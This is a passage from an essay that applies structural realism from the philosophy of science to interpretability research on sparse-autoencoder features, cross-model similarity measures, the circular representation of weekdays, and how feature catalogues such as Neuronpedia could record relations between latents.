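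Lan and colleagues also removed most of the pairs before calculating the scores. They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation and similar tokens, pairs without a shared keyword among their most activating tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 10% to 30% of the pairs remained. As they say, their result shows that parts of the feature spaces correspond, not that whole dictionaries do.

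The Gemma SAEs are not fully independent either. The DeepMind interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. This probably matters less here than in comparisons within one model, because the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. Lan and colleagues also found above-chance similarity between Pythia models.

Groups of related features were also similar across models. Between Pythia 70M and 160M, the SVCCA score was 0.65 for 126 calendar features and 0.83 for 24 features about emotions, compared with 0.07 and 0.15 for random pairings. The circular arrangement of days and months also recurs across models. So some relations among features persist when the model changes as well as the SAE.

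### Retention that proves nothing

A good SAE has to preserve the distances among activations whether or not structural realism is true. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, it must preserve their geometry. The reasoning takes one line. If the SAE rebuilds x as x̂ and y as ŷ, each with an error of at most ε, then

| ‖x̂ − ŷ‖ − ‖x − y‖ | ≤ 2ε.

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs every activation to within an error of ε, the distance between any two reconstructions differs from the distance between the original activations by at most 2ε. Two SAEs that are both this accurate must therefore agree on every distance to within 4ε, even if they have no features in common. Their agreement shows only that both reconstruct activations accurately, which is what they were trained to do.

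The guarantee is weaker for small distances. The main SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' study explained about 89% of the variance, so their typical error was about a third (√0.11) of an activation's typical distance from the average. When activations are closer together than this, the error could change which ones are nearest to each other. SAEs will therefore agree almost automatically about large distances, but not necessarily about which activations are close neighbours.

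This weakens the parallel with Fresnel and Maxwell at its most important point. Worrall claimed that physicists had kept Fresnel's equations as well as his successful predictions. Even an instrumentalist expects a new theory of light to agree with the old measurements of brightness. An SAE is trained on activations, so their Gram matrix corresponds to those measurements and not to Fresnel's equations. A structural realist needs a change of method to preserve relations that go beyond the data, such as which features are parts of others or which work together.

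Parameter decomposition has a similar guarantee. Its parts have to add up to the original weights, so together they compute the same function as the network. Their agreement with the network's behaviour therefore can't support structural realism either.

### What would be a real test?

A relation's survival across methods counts as evidence only if the relation could have failed to survive. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control for features by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. The trained model's stable features are therefore not just a product of the SAE's objective. A structural realist could apply the same control to relations by checking whether the arrangement of features also appears in an untrained model.

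Methods that don't try to reconstruct activations would provide a stronger test. Principal component analysis (PCA) is only a partial example, because it chooses its directions to minimise reconstruction error. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used PCA to show that the activations for neighbouring patches of an image form connected shapes in DINO, an image model. The paper argues that PCA cannot create curvature that was not there, because it is linear. If PCA and an SAE found the same pattern, that would rule out sparsity as its source. But minimising reconstruction error forces PCA to preserve large distances, much as it does an SAE.

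The calendar order of the days has passed two better tests, either of which it could have failed. Karkada and colleagues derived a circle from how often words occur together in text, without decomposing any activations. Wurgaft and colleagues searched from outputs back to activations, and their results also favoured the curve of days over a straight line.

The same example shows that researchers can also abandon relations. Engels and colleagues took the circle as a sign that the model represents time continuously, but Gupta and colleagues' measurements suggested seven separate states in Llama. If Gupta and colleagues are right, researchers can keep the claim that the days are ordered but must give up the claim that the representation is continuous. Both claims are about structure, so a pessimist can argue by induction from abandoned structures as well as from abandoned units.

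Parameter decomposition could provide an independent test if researchers looked beyond the network's function, which the method must preserve. For example, they could check whether the parts of the weights that matter for Monday overlap more with those for Tuesday than with those for Thursday.

Researchers could also answer Kyle Stanford's objection by specifying, before the next method is developed, which relations they expect to find with it, among which inputs and to what accuracy. Calendar order would be a safe prediction by now. Predicting that "science" will remain part of "Einstein" in a method without an SAE's sparsity penalty would be riskier, and success would be better evidence.

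### Are methods enough like theories?

Interpretability methods are procedures, which aren't true or false the way theories are, so the comparison with physics has to concern the assumptions behind the methods. SAEs suit this comparison fairly well because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, their users assume that activations are sums of a few directions. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs mostly share that assumption, so replacing one with the other is more like improving an instrument than giving up the ether theory. Moving from directions to manifolds is closer to a change of theory.

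Physicists also stopped believing in the ether, but interpretability researchers have not abandoned directions in the same way. The additive model of manifolds includes single directions as a special case, and probes remain useful for detecting many properties. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. Someone who follows this advice can use several dictionaries without believing that any of them is the true one.

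The no-miracles half of the argument also needs successes that would be surprising if the theory were false. Fresnel's theory, for example, predicted a bright spot at the center of a disc's shadow. SAE features have predicted some effects of steering, but in AxBench they steered models much less well than a simple prompt did. If a method has had little success, there is less to explain by supposing that its units or its structure are real.

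The history is also short, with about half a dozen changes of method, many of them made by overlapping groups of researchers who studied the same few models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P.D. Magnus and Craig Callender object even to arguments from the whole history of science, because nobody knows how often successful theories are approximately true. They recommend arguing for realism case by case. For neural networks, this would mean judging calendar order, the composition of "Einstein" and the arrangement of emotion features separately, by how well each holds up when tested with methods that could have failed to find it.

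## Is there anything to a feature beyond its place in the structure?

If calendar order and the composition of "Einstein" pass every such test, both forms of structural realism would accept them as real relations but still disagree about whether each feature also has a nature that we cannot know. In physics, this disagreement can look impossible to settle because nobody can inspect what lies behind the equations. Researchers can inspect any part of a neural network, so they should be able to say what a hidden nature would be and whether there is one. The philosophers in this debate were writing about physics and do not claim that their arguments apply to features.

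### Can we separate a thing's nature from its structure?

Psillos (2001), in *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, doubts that structural realism is viable, whether philosophers reach it by building up from experience or by weakening ordinary realism. He objects, among other things, that a thing's nature and its structure form a continuum. Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, quotes him as saying that scientists who describe an entity's nature normally ascribe to it "a grouping of basic properties and relations", and then describe its behaviour with equations. A physicist explaining what an electron is, for example, would give its mass, charge and spin and the laws that involve them. Psillos concludes that we can know a thing's nature as well as we can know its structure.

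The same seems to be true of features. A researcher might describe the "capital" direction by its angle to "in France", the cities on which it is active, and how the output changes when somebody removes it. Each fact tells us more about what the feature is, but each is about relations, so the researcher is still describing structure and not a nature beyond it.

Frigg and Votsis reply that a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, is sharply distinct from its intension, or meaning. In Quine's example, the creatures with a heart are the same as the creatures with a kidney, but having a heart is not having a kidney. If the extension captures a property's structure, the meaning adds its nature. In the four-city layer, the "capital" direction is active for Paris and Rome but not for Lyon and Turin. A direction for names that don't end in "n" would be active for the same two cities.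 To tell the two directions apart, we would have to try another name, such as London, which is a capital but ends in "n".

This reply draws the sharp line between structure and nature that Psillos asks for, but it identifies a feature's nature with its meaning, and an epistemic structural realist might mean something else by "nature". Frigg and Votsis call talk of natures a "red herring" that adds only vagueness to the view.

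### Does it help to leave the entities unnamed?

Ladyman objects that the epistemic view does not solve the problem that motivated it, which is that scientists keep changing their minds about what exists. It is not clear how admitting that we don't know the natures of things helps with this.

He had in mind a version of the view that the philosopher Grover Maxwell built on an idea of Frank Ramsey's. It replaces each of a theory's terms for unobservable things with a variable, so that "the ether transmits light" becomes roughly "something transmits light". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the new sentence is still about exactly the same entities, including the ether, and only describes them instead of naming them. If the old theory was wrong about what exists, the new sentence is arguably wrong in the same way. The problem gets worse if a term's meaning depends on the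 whole theory, because a change of theory then also changes what the "something" is supposed to be.

The two dictionaries for the four cities show the difficulty. Without the labels, the two-entry dictionary lists one thing active for Paris and Rome and another active for Paris and Lyon. The three-entry dictionary lists three things, each active for a single city. If each list is meant to be complete, they still contradict each other about how many things there are, so leaving the features unnamed does not remove the disagreement.

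An epistemic structural realist could retreat further and believe only what the dictionaries share, which is the square arrangement of the cities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matteo Morganti takes a similar position in physics, remaining agnostic about whether there are any individuals besides the relations. This avoids the contradiction, but the epistemic view then differs from the ontic one only in suspending judgement about individual features, whereas the ontic view denies that they are basic.

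### What could a network hide?

Votsis explains in his thesis, *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories* (2004), that Worrall never doubted the angles in Fresnel's equations for light, or the intensities of the beams, which physicists can measure. Worrall was agnostic only about what is vibrating. The measured intensity is the square of its amplitude, but we can't tell from the equations whether it is an ether, a field or something else.

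A network seems to have no counterpart to this. Later layers respond to the activation, and researchers can print it out. This suggests an argument against the epistemic view. Everything about how a network runs depends on its weights, inputs and the machine it runs on, and we can examine all of these. So nothing about a feature is hidden in the way the vibrating thing was. A company may keep its weights secret, but that is a different kind of ignorance, because publishing the weights would end it.

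The argument has a gap, because we can know every number without knowing every fact about the numbers. Archaeologists, for example, can copy every sign of an undeciphered script without knowing what the text means. To close the gap, we have to consider four main candidates for the hidden nature of a feature.

A feature's coordinates are the obvious candidate for something beyond its place in the structure, and we know them exactly. The "capital" direction, for example, is (0.6, 0.8). An epistemic structural realist can answer that coordinates are not the feature's nature, because researchers can rotate a transformer's residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same output with different coordinates. This is correct, but it does not help the epistemic view, because if only the notation changes, the coordinates are labels with no hidden fact behind them. The axes do matter next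 to a ReLU, but there the coordinates give the direction's position relative to the units, which is a relation.

A feature's physical realisation is also known. Activations are stored as electric charges in memory chips, which engineers understand well enough to manufacture. But moving the network to other hardware would not change what the "capital" direction does. Frigg and Votsis mention that a lead ball bouncing on a spring and the voltage across a condenser can obey the same equation. The two systems are still different to a physicist, but someone studying what a network computes would not count a feature as different because it runs on a different kind of chip.

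One could ask further what electric charge is in itself. Frank Jackson, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to the epistemic view, writes that "we know next to nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world". Rae Langton and David Lewis defend similar views, which they call humility. If they are right, whatever physically realizes an activation has an intrinsic nature we don't know. But the same is true of tables and chairs, and this intrinsic nature would be the same for a "capital" feature as for a meaningless direction, so it is not the nature of a feature.

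The feature's content is a better candidate, because researchers often don't know it. Similarity geometry alone does not determine what an activation is about. On the accounts considered earlier, that depends on the activation's links to inputs and outputs, how the network uses it and perhaps the history of training. These are all relations, though some extend beyond the network, so content is relational too. When researchers don't know a feature's content, they can usually say what would settle it, as the score for London would in the toy layer. Training history is harder to establish, because no one can recover it from the weights alone, but the people who trained the network could have kept a record.

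Qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are a possible exception. Peter Unger thought they were the part of reality that is not structural. If a network had experiences, its activations might have qualities that no list of numbers could capture. The evidence about representational geometry does not bear on this, and researchers who ask what a feature represents are not usually asking about it.

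The last candidate is the fact that the network really uses a given direction. Plain realists care most about this one, since it would make one dictionary right and another wrong. Suppose a unit in the next layer has incoming weights (0.6, 0.8). It responds when an activation moves along the "capital" direction, which is a side of the square, and ignores movement along "in France", so it uses "capital". Suppose a second unit has incoming weights (7, 1). Its input is 50 for Paris, 25 for Rome, 25 for Lyon and 0 for Turin, so it uses the square's diagonal and in effect counts how many of the two properties a city has.

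Use is a relation between a direction and whatever reads it, so it makes no sense to ask which direction a network uses without saying which part of the network uses it. Researchers know little about which parts of a large model read which directions, but they have the weights and can find out more. A plain realist could insist that one direction is the real unit even after we have listed everything that reads it and all its effects. That fact would be hidden, and the realist would have to explain why anyone should believe in it.

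None of the four candidates is both a fact about the feature in particular and something we cannot know. This counts against the epistemic view but does not by itself favour the ontic one, because a plain realist can agree that nothing is hidden and say, with Psillos, that the properties we can read off are the feature's nature.

One argument for the ontic view is stronger for neural networks than for physics. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam recommend their version of the view partly because it leaves no gap between what exists and what we can know. Frigg and Votsis ask why there should be no such gap, and note that an epistemic structural realist can avoid the problem by not asserting that unknowable things exist. Their question is fair in physics, where nothing guarantees that we can know everything about nature. But networks are artefacts, and their designers had no need to put anything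 into a feature besides numbers and operations on them, so the burden of proof is on those who think there is more to a feature.

### Can there be relations without relata?

Anyone who responds by eliminating features altogether faces the best-known objection to ontic structural realism. Chakravartty's 1998 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody can intelligibly believe in relations without believing that "some things are related". Psillos likewise argues in *The Structure, the Whole Structure, and Nothing but the Structure?* (2006) that structures need objects. If there are no features, it is hard to see what the angle between "capital" and "in France" relates.

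Defenders of the ontic view reply, among other things, that we can study a relation such as "larger than" without mentioning any large or small things. That is true of the relation in general, but a network running on a computer is a particular thing. Van Fraassen objects that if only structure exists, we can no longer distinguish a physical structure from a mathematical one. For a network, this would mean there was no difference between running it and merely specifying it.

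Ladyman and Ross reply that the relata exist but turn out to be structures themselves. In a network, a feature direction is a pattern across units, and each unit is a pattern of weights. Frigg and Votsis point out that this starts an infinite regress, because stopping at any level would bring the objection back. Defenders therefore have to deny that there is a fundamental level. A physicist may be able to accept that, but in a network the regress seems to stop after a few steps, at single numbers in memory. Going further means turning to the physics of the chip, where the question is no longer about features.

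Another reply treats an object as a bundle of properties and relations, with nothing underneath that has them. The "capital" direction would then be the bundle of its angles, its scores on the inputs and its effects. Frigg and Votsis think this makes the ontic view coherent but leaves the old problem of what holds a bundle together. For a feature, a fairly modest answer could be that all the scores come from a single direction, so changing the direction changes them together.

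Steven French and Décio Krause keep the objects but deny that they are individuals. In their mathematics, some objects cannot meaningfully be called identical or different. This would suit duplicate units, since the network's function doesn't determine how many of them there are. It suits features less well, because researchers can usually tell features apart. Votsis reports in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits* that Ladyman never meant to say that no objects exist, although he admits that some of his early statements gave that impression.

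There is a much simpler reply for the relations that RSA and CKA measure, because their relata are inputs rather than features. Each row of the Gram matrix belongs to an input, such as "cat" or "dog", so eliminating features removes no rows. For example, the distance of 1.41 is a relation between the cat and the dog in the toy layer.

The eliminativist can often rewrite angles between feature directions, although these look more difficult. By the result Xv = Ka, a direction v built from the data can be replaced by a list a of coefficients on inputs, and the Gram matrix K then fixes its angle to any other such direction. The apparent relation between two features is then a more complicated relation among inputs.

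This reply relies on inputs, which are images or strings of text, and nobody has argued that these are only positions in a structure. Someone who makes the reply therefore eliminates features but is an ordinary realist about other things. This position is coherent, but far less radical than the claim that everything is structure.

Psillos also argues that ontic structural realism cannot account for causation, because causes seem to be objects. French replies that structural realists can adopt a thinner account of causation that does not require objects. An eliminativist about features in a neural network has an easier answer. When steering changes the output, the cause is the change from one activation to another, and activations exist even if features do not. Someone who also wants to eliminate activations cannot give this answer.

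### Keeping the feature but not its hidden nature

Esfeld and Lam's moderate ontic structural realism keeps the objects and denies only that they have properties beyond their relations, so it avoids the objection that relations need relata. On this view, the "capital" direction is as real as the square it belongs to.

Critics reply that a thing with only relational properties is not a thing at all. In 1903 Russell objected that numbers can't be merely positions in a series, because they "must be intrinsically something" if they are to be anything at all. This objection is much weaker for features, because a feature direction is already a list of numbers in a machine. The moderate view is therefore false of activations as physical states, which have voltages and locations. It is plausible only for features as parts of a representation, where the numbers and voltages could change without making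 a difference.

Frigg and Votsis raise another difficulty. If objects have no intrinsic properties, something else has to make each of them the individual it is. Esfeld and Lam say that relations are enough, but do not explain how. In the four-city layer, distances alone would not be enough. Reflecting the square so that Rome and Lyon swap places also swaps the "capital" and "in France" directions, while every distance stays the same. The geometry shows that there are two directions at right angles, but not which is which. Once we know which corner is Rome, only one of them can be "capital". The moderate view can therefore answer this difficulty if its relations include those between activations and inputs.

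Holger Lyre proposes the reverse combination, with objects that have intrinsic properties but are not individuals. He identifies the intrinsic properties with the properties that symmetry transformations leave unchanged, such as electric charge. In a network, rotating the activations doesn't change the dimension of the subspace that contains a feature manifold. For the circle of days, that dimension is two. Frigg and Votsis find it unclear why being unchanged should make a property intrinsic. The same doubt applies to the subspace's dimension, since it is a fact about how the directions in the subspace are related.

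Chakravartty takes a different middle course, which he calls semirealism. He distinguishes abstract structure, the purely formal kind that Newman's objection applies to, from concrete structure, which consists of particular relations between particular properties. The properties that matter are causal ones, which give a thing dispositions, as mass disposes a body to accelerate at a certain rate when a force acts on it. Someone who knows how a body responds to forces already knows something about its mass, so knowledge of structure includes knowledge of natures, and the main claim of the epistemic view is false.

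He nevertheless rejects Psillos's view that there is no sharp line between nature and structure, because a thing's nature is permanent and its relations are not. A body has its mass even when no force is acting on it, and so when there is no relation between force and acceleration to observe.

Semirealism fits networks well in some respects. A model stored on a disk has no activations, but its weights already determine what would happen if an activation moved along the "capital" direction, so this disposition exists before anybody runs the model. A semirealist could say that such dispositions are the feature's nature, and that researchers learn about them by steering.

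The disposition, however, belongs to the direction together with the later layers that use it. A body keeps its mass wherever it goes, but if somebody replaced those layers, the "capital" direction could have entirely different effects while keeping the same coordinates and the same score on every city. This makes the disposition relational, which brings Chakravartty's reading of a feature closer to that of Esfeld and Lam.

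Chakravartty also advises us to believe in detection properties, which are causally linked to our instruments, and to suspend judgement about auxiliary properties, which are the others that a theory attributes to things. Fresnel's intensities and directions of travel are detection properties, and the ether is auxiliary. For an SAE feature, the detection properties would be its activity on the inputs tried so far and its measured effect on the output. The label "capital" and the claim that the feature cannot be divided further would be auxiliary. Auxiliary properties can become detection properties, and testing the feature on London would be a step towards that for the label.

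This advice is sensible, but it excludes less than one might hope. Frigg and Votsis worry about how to identify detection properties in physics, and Chakravartty admits that it is much easier with hindsight. In neural networks, these properties are too easy to find, because researchers can measure the scores and effects of any direction they choose, including directions that nobody would call features. Semirealism therefore justifies belief in the causal properties of every direction, but doesn't settle which directions belong in a catalogue of features.

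David Papineau has complained that, in views of this kind, "restriction of belief to structural claims is in fact no restriction at all". Chakravartty accepts that his view is close to ordinary realism, but answers that careful realists had already become structuralists without saying so. Interpretability researchers who describe a feature only by when it is active and what it does may have done the same.

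### What is left of the epistemic view?

The epistemic view is false as a claim about everything we can know about a network, but a weaker version is true of comparisons. Someone who has only the Gram matrices of two layers can find out whether the layers match up to a rotation. They cannot recover the coordinates, identify which directions were single units, or distinguish nine copies of a unit from one unit with its activations tripled. The epistemic view is correct for that person. But their ignorance comes from the method, and anyone with access to both networks can remove much of it by inspecting them directly.

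The limit to learning only relations is harder to remove when one of the systems being compared is a brain. Neuroscientists record from a small share of the neurons, or measure blocks of tissue, and they cannot read the connections the way engineers can read a network's weights. A structural realist who says that comparing brains with networks yields only relations is describing a real limit, at least for now.

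Even when two networks are fully open to inspection, a comparison can leave something out without there being a hidden fact to find. CKA does miss some facts, such as whether a layer contains duplicate units, and for those we should look more closely. But there is usually no fact about whether the third coordinate of one model's residual stream corresponds to the third coordinate of another's, because each model's training started from its own arbitrary choice of numbers. On the epistemic view, we are ignorant of something in both cases, but the ontic view is right that in the second there is nothing to know.

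Poincaré's reasons for structural realism fit this weaker claim better than Worrall's do. Worrall was concerned with what lies behind the phenomena. Poincaré was also looking for what different minds can have in common when each has only its own sensations, and he found it in relations. Similarly, two networks trained from different starting points have coordinates that cannot be compared directly, but relations that can. Sensations are private, whereas we can read the coordinates of both networks, and we still find that only the relations carry over from one to the other.

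## How should features be catalogued on each view?

Public catalogues mostly give each feature its own entry, which suits a plain realist about features. But if only relations carry over from one network to another, an entry with only a direction and a label omits the relations, which matter most. Each form of structural realism implies a different change to these catalogues. The researchers who build them do not draw on structural realism or propose these changes, which are an application of the philosophy.

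### What do existing catalogues contain?

Neuronpedia, a website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets people search about 50 million "latents" (dictionary features) and other vectors. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues prefer the word "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) because it distinguishes the directions an SAE has learned from the features that researchers suppose the language model has.

Each entry stands for one latent's direction. It typically shows a written label, the passages on which the latent is most active, how often it is active, which next words it makes more or less likely, and which other latents have the most similar directions. Visitors can test an entry on their own text and collect entries in lists.

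Many of the dictionaries describe the same layers, so their 50 million entries are not an estimate of how many features language models have. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They covered three places in each layer, with two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and two levels of sparsity. That makes 12 dictionaries and more than 1.6 million entries for a single layer. A few layers also have dictionaries of about a million latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262,000-latent dictionaries for finding features connected to behaviour, but says smaller ones may also be useful and does not present any one dictionary as the correct list.

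### How do researchers write and score labels?

Language models write most of the labels. Researchers show a model some passages on which a latent is active, with the amount of activity on each word, and ask what the passages have in common. EleutherAI, a research group, also gives the labelling model the next words that the latent promotes. It finds these words by taking the dot product of the latent's direction with the vector that the model being studied uses to score each possible next word. This captures the latent's direct effect on the output but misses what later layers do with the direction.

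EleutherAI scores a label by using it to predict whether the latent is active in a passage. A good label should pick out most of the passages on which the latent is active (high recall) and few others (high precision). The score depends on which inactive passages are in the test. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "Wednesday", and we test the labels "Wednesday" and "days of the week" on 100 passages with the word and 100 without it. Both labels pick out all of the first 100. If the other 100 are random text and two of them mention another day, the broader label still has a precision of 100/102, or 98%. If all of the other 100 mention another day, its precision falls to 50%.

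A label can also describe what activates a latent without describing what the latent does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five ways of scoring labels, one of which tests a label against the effects of changing the latent's activity. This method explained some latents that existing methods had missed.

In 2026 Neuronpedia tried a newer method that labels latents without example passages. It gives a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, only the latent's direction. The resulting labels were sometimes reasonable and sometimes matched the older ones, but Neuronpedia says somebody still needs to test the method properly and explain why it works.

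### "Wednesday" as a direction with a label

Entry 4080 on Neuronpedia describes a latent from layer 1 of GPT-2 small, in a dictionary of 24,576:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | days of the week |
| Label by GPT-4o mini | references to the day "Wednesday." |
| Most promoted next words | morning (1.38), afternoon (1.36), evening (1.27), night (1.21) |
| How often it is active | 0.017% of tokens, or about 1 in 5,900 |
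| Lists that include it | none |

A plain realist would see this entry as a record of one thing in the network, with some doubt about its name. An epistemic structural realist could keep the entry but would treat the direction's coordinates as only notation. On this view, the entry describes the feature by its activity on each input, its angles to other directions and its effects on the output. The entry should also specify the model, layer and dictionary, because the coordinates mean nothing without them.

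The label is provisional on this view. The two models' labels differ on whether the latent responds to one day or to all seven, and a researcher could settle this by testing the latent on the other six days. The catalogue should therefore record the source of each label and which tests the label has passed.

Links between entries matter more than labels, but the catalogue has to state which relation each link stands for. By Newman's argument, we would learn almost nothing from being told only that entry 4080 stands in some relation to six others. The cosines between their directions, or how often they are active together, would be informative. This design therefore suits the milder versions of the epistemic view but not Russell and Carnap's, on which we could not know which relation a link stands for.

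### "Wednesday" as a position on a circle

An eliminativist would list the days of the week but not Wednesday. The entry would describe the plane that contains the circle and the similarities between the days. In the idealised circle, the row for the input "Wednesday" is:

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

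The eliminativist can record the plane without choosing axes. If u and v are two directions of length 1 at right angles in the plane, the matrix

P = uuᵀ + vvᵀ

projects any activation onto it. Now rotate the axes by an angle t, so that u′ = u cos t + v sin t and v′ = v cos t − u sin t. In u′u′ᵀ + v′v′ᵀ the mixed terms cancel and the rest adds up to uuᵀ + vvᵀ, so P stays the same. But P does change if we rotate the whole activation space, and then only the plane's dimension and the table of similarities stay the same. A catalogue limited to those two would not tell anybody where to find the circle in a particular model. An eliminativist who wants a usable catalogue has to include P as bookkeeping.

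Engels and colleagues give some evidence that a position on the circle describes well what the model uses. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved an activation to another day's position in the plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they also varied the distance from the centre in Mistral, the results suggested that the angle represents the day. In the circles from the dictionaries, distance from the centre reflected something like intensity, so they suggest that a cone may describe them better. An entry could record the angle and the distance separately.

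If Gupta and colleagues are right that the days are seven separate states, the entry should list seven positions and not claim that the points between them represent anything.

### "Wednesday" as part of a group

On the moderate view, features keep their entries, but what makes a feature the one it is are its relations to inputs, outputs and other features. Suppose that an SAE covers the idealised circle with three latents, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart, and that A points at Monday. Because activity cannot be negative, the SAE rebuilds each day from the one or two latents nearest to it:

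| Day | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

No latent stands for Wednesday, so Wednesday's entry would be a combination of latents, mostly B with a little A. B is most active on Wednesday and Thursday and less active on Tuesday and Friday, so a labelling model might name it after Wednesday and Thursday. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a latent in layer 1 of GPT-2 small a label like this, "specific days of the week, particularly Wednesdays and Thursdays". We can't tell from the label whether that latent works the way B does.

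In an example from Goodfire, one Llama latent is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label fits its own latent, but neither indicates that the two latents lie at opposite ends of a single temperature curve. A catalogue built on the moderate view would label the group "temperature" and give each latent's place on the curve in its entry.

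Some public entries are already grouped. One list on Neuronpedia, called "Day of the Week - Spectral Clustering Experiment", collects latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Engels and colleagues also used spectral clustering to find the circle of days in a dictionary for that layer. The list gives the group's members but not the relations between them, which the moderate view would require.

### When is a catalogue complete?

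A catalogue can only be complete with respect to something, and each view suggests a different standard:

| View | Complete when | Duplicate | Missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The entries predict all relations of the stated kinds, on stated inputs and to a stated accuracy | Two entries that no known relation distinguishes | A feature needed to predict a known relation |
| Eliminative | The listed subspaces and arrangements account for the whole structure | Two descriptions of one subspace or arrangement | A part of the structure that no entry covers |
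| Moderate | Every link from an entry leads to another entry | Two entries with the same place in the structure | A place in the structure that has no entry |

Reconstruction accuracy is not enough on any of these views, because it is too easy to achieve. A dictionary with one direction for every input in a data set would reconstruct all of them perfectly. For a less extreme example, suppose a model represents seven days and three times of day by adding one direction for each. Ten entries describe every combination, but so do 21 entries such as "Wednesday morning" and "Friday night". The longer list is no more complete, and it hides what Wednesday morning and Wednesday night have in common.

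The eliminativist's standard has a similar weakness. If the listed subspaces are at right angles, with projections P₁, P₂ and so on, the Gram matrix splits into

XXᵀ = XP₁Xᵀ + XP₂Xᵀ + … + XRXᵀ,

where R projects onto whatever the catalogue leaves out. The last term measures how much of the similarity structure is missing. One can make it zero by listing the whole activation space as a single entry, though, so the eliminativist also needs a rule for dividing the space. Subspaces in superposition are not at right angles, which adds terms that belong to pairs of entries.

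### Which entries are duplicates?

Two more entries from the day-of-the-week list show that labels are a poor guide to duplicates. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled both entry 6531 and Neuronpedia's entry 22596 "days of the week", and both are active on about 0.08% of tokens. Entry 6531 promotes "afternoon" (1.43), "morning" (1.31) and "evening" (1.30). Entry 22596 promotes "morning" about half as strongly (0.70), then "emphatically" (0.69) and "unequivocally" (0.66). The two latents could respond to the same days in different kinds of sentence. On the moderate view they are different features, because they have different effects. GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave the same label to a third member of the list, which GPT-4o mini described on Neuronpedia as "repeated mentions of the word 'Monday'".

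If two latents matched in every known relation, an epistemic structural realist could merge their entries for convenience but could not conclude that they were one feature, since they might differ in their unknown natures. A moderate structural realist would normally conclude that they were one feature, except in symmetric cases such as the perfect heptagon, where the seven days are distinct even though each has the same pattern of distances to the others.

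Latents can also recur across layers. On Neuronpedia, an entry for "Wednesday" in layer 5 promotes the same four words, in the same order, as entry 4080 in layer 1. The residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, so both entries may describe the same signal. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers, they also got latents that represented more or less the same concept. They went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar ones in later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. This is roughly how strongly the first latent would activate the second if its output passed through unchanged, so their test for duplicates uses a causal relation.

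The plane that represents days of the week can also span layers. Engels and colleagues found such a plane with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 8 of Mistral and used it to change the day in layer 6. The intended answer then outscored the original by 2.32 on average. A plane they fitted directly to layer 8's activations had almost no such effect in layer 6. A single entry for the SAE's plane could therefore cover several layers.

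### Which entries are missing?

A list can omit a latent that belongs in it. One latent from layer 7 of GPT-2 small promotes the names of all seven days, but according to Neuronpedia it is not in any list. The word it promotes most is "behalf", so it probably responds to the word "on", which can come before "behalf" or the name of a day. If so, it predicts a day instead of detecting one. Leaving it out of the day-of-the-week list is correct if the structure of the days includes only similarities among inputs, but the list is incomplete if the structure includes effects on the output.

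A catalogue can also omit positions. Engels and colleagues found a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral but not in GPT-2. They also found "winter" between December and January. A researcher who assumed that the circle had exactly seven positions, one for each day, would have missed "weekend".

### Why keep lists of directions?

Lists of directions are easy to search. On Neuronpedia, people can search for labels by meaning, or enter a text and see which latents are most active on it. A table of similarities can't be searched in similar ways unless somebody labels its parts.

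Directions also take little compute to use once found. Monitoring a model for one topic requires only a dot product per token and a threshold. A direction can detect Wednesday even though it can't put the days in order. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use Gemma Scope 2 to debug models and audit AI agents. Bhalla and colleagues, who argue for manifolds, cite work that used SAEs to debug deployed models and to find possible biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

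However, McDougall and colleagues say that training a comprehensive set of SAEs takes far more resources than making steering vectors or probes. In AxBench, automatically labelled SAE features also detected concepts less well than directions researchers found from labelled examples. Someone who already knows what to monitor may therefore do better with a probe, which is still a single direction. A catalogue is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

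For that person, misleading labels are a more serious problem. Bhalla and colleagues warn that people who inspect one direction of a manifold may find no meaning in it, or "hallucinate a spurious one". They also attribute some steering failures to treating parts of manifolds as separate features.

### Tools that list groups

Several groups have mapped whole dictionaries. Google PAIR placed 16,384 Gemma latents on a two-dimensional map, sorted them into nested clusters and had a language model label the clusters. Goodfire made a similar map of the Llama latents that customers could use for steering and classification. Positions on such maps don't always reflect meaning. Many latents for formatting tokens were far from the rest, which Goodfire suggests may be because those tokens have unusually large activations. Each point on these maps still represents a single direction.

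Goodfire's 2026 pipeline instead uses the Ising method described earlier to list groups of latents, along with the shape of the activations in the space each group spans. This is closest to the catalogue the moderate view requires, because it keeps the latents and adds their relations. An eliminativist could then discard the latents and keep the shapes.

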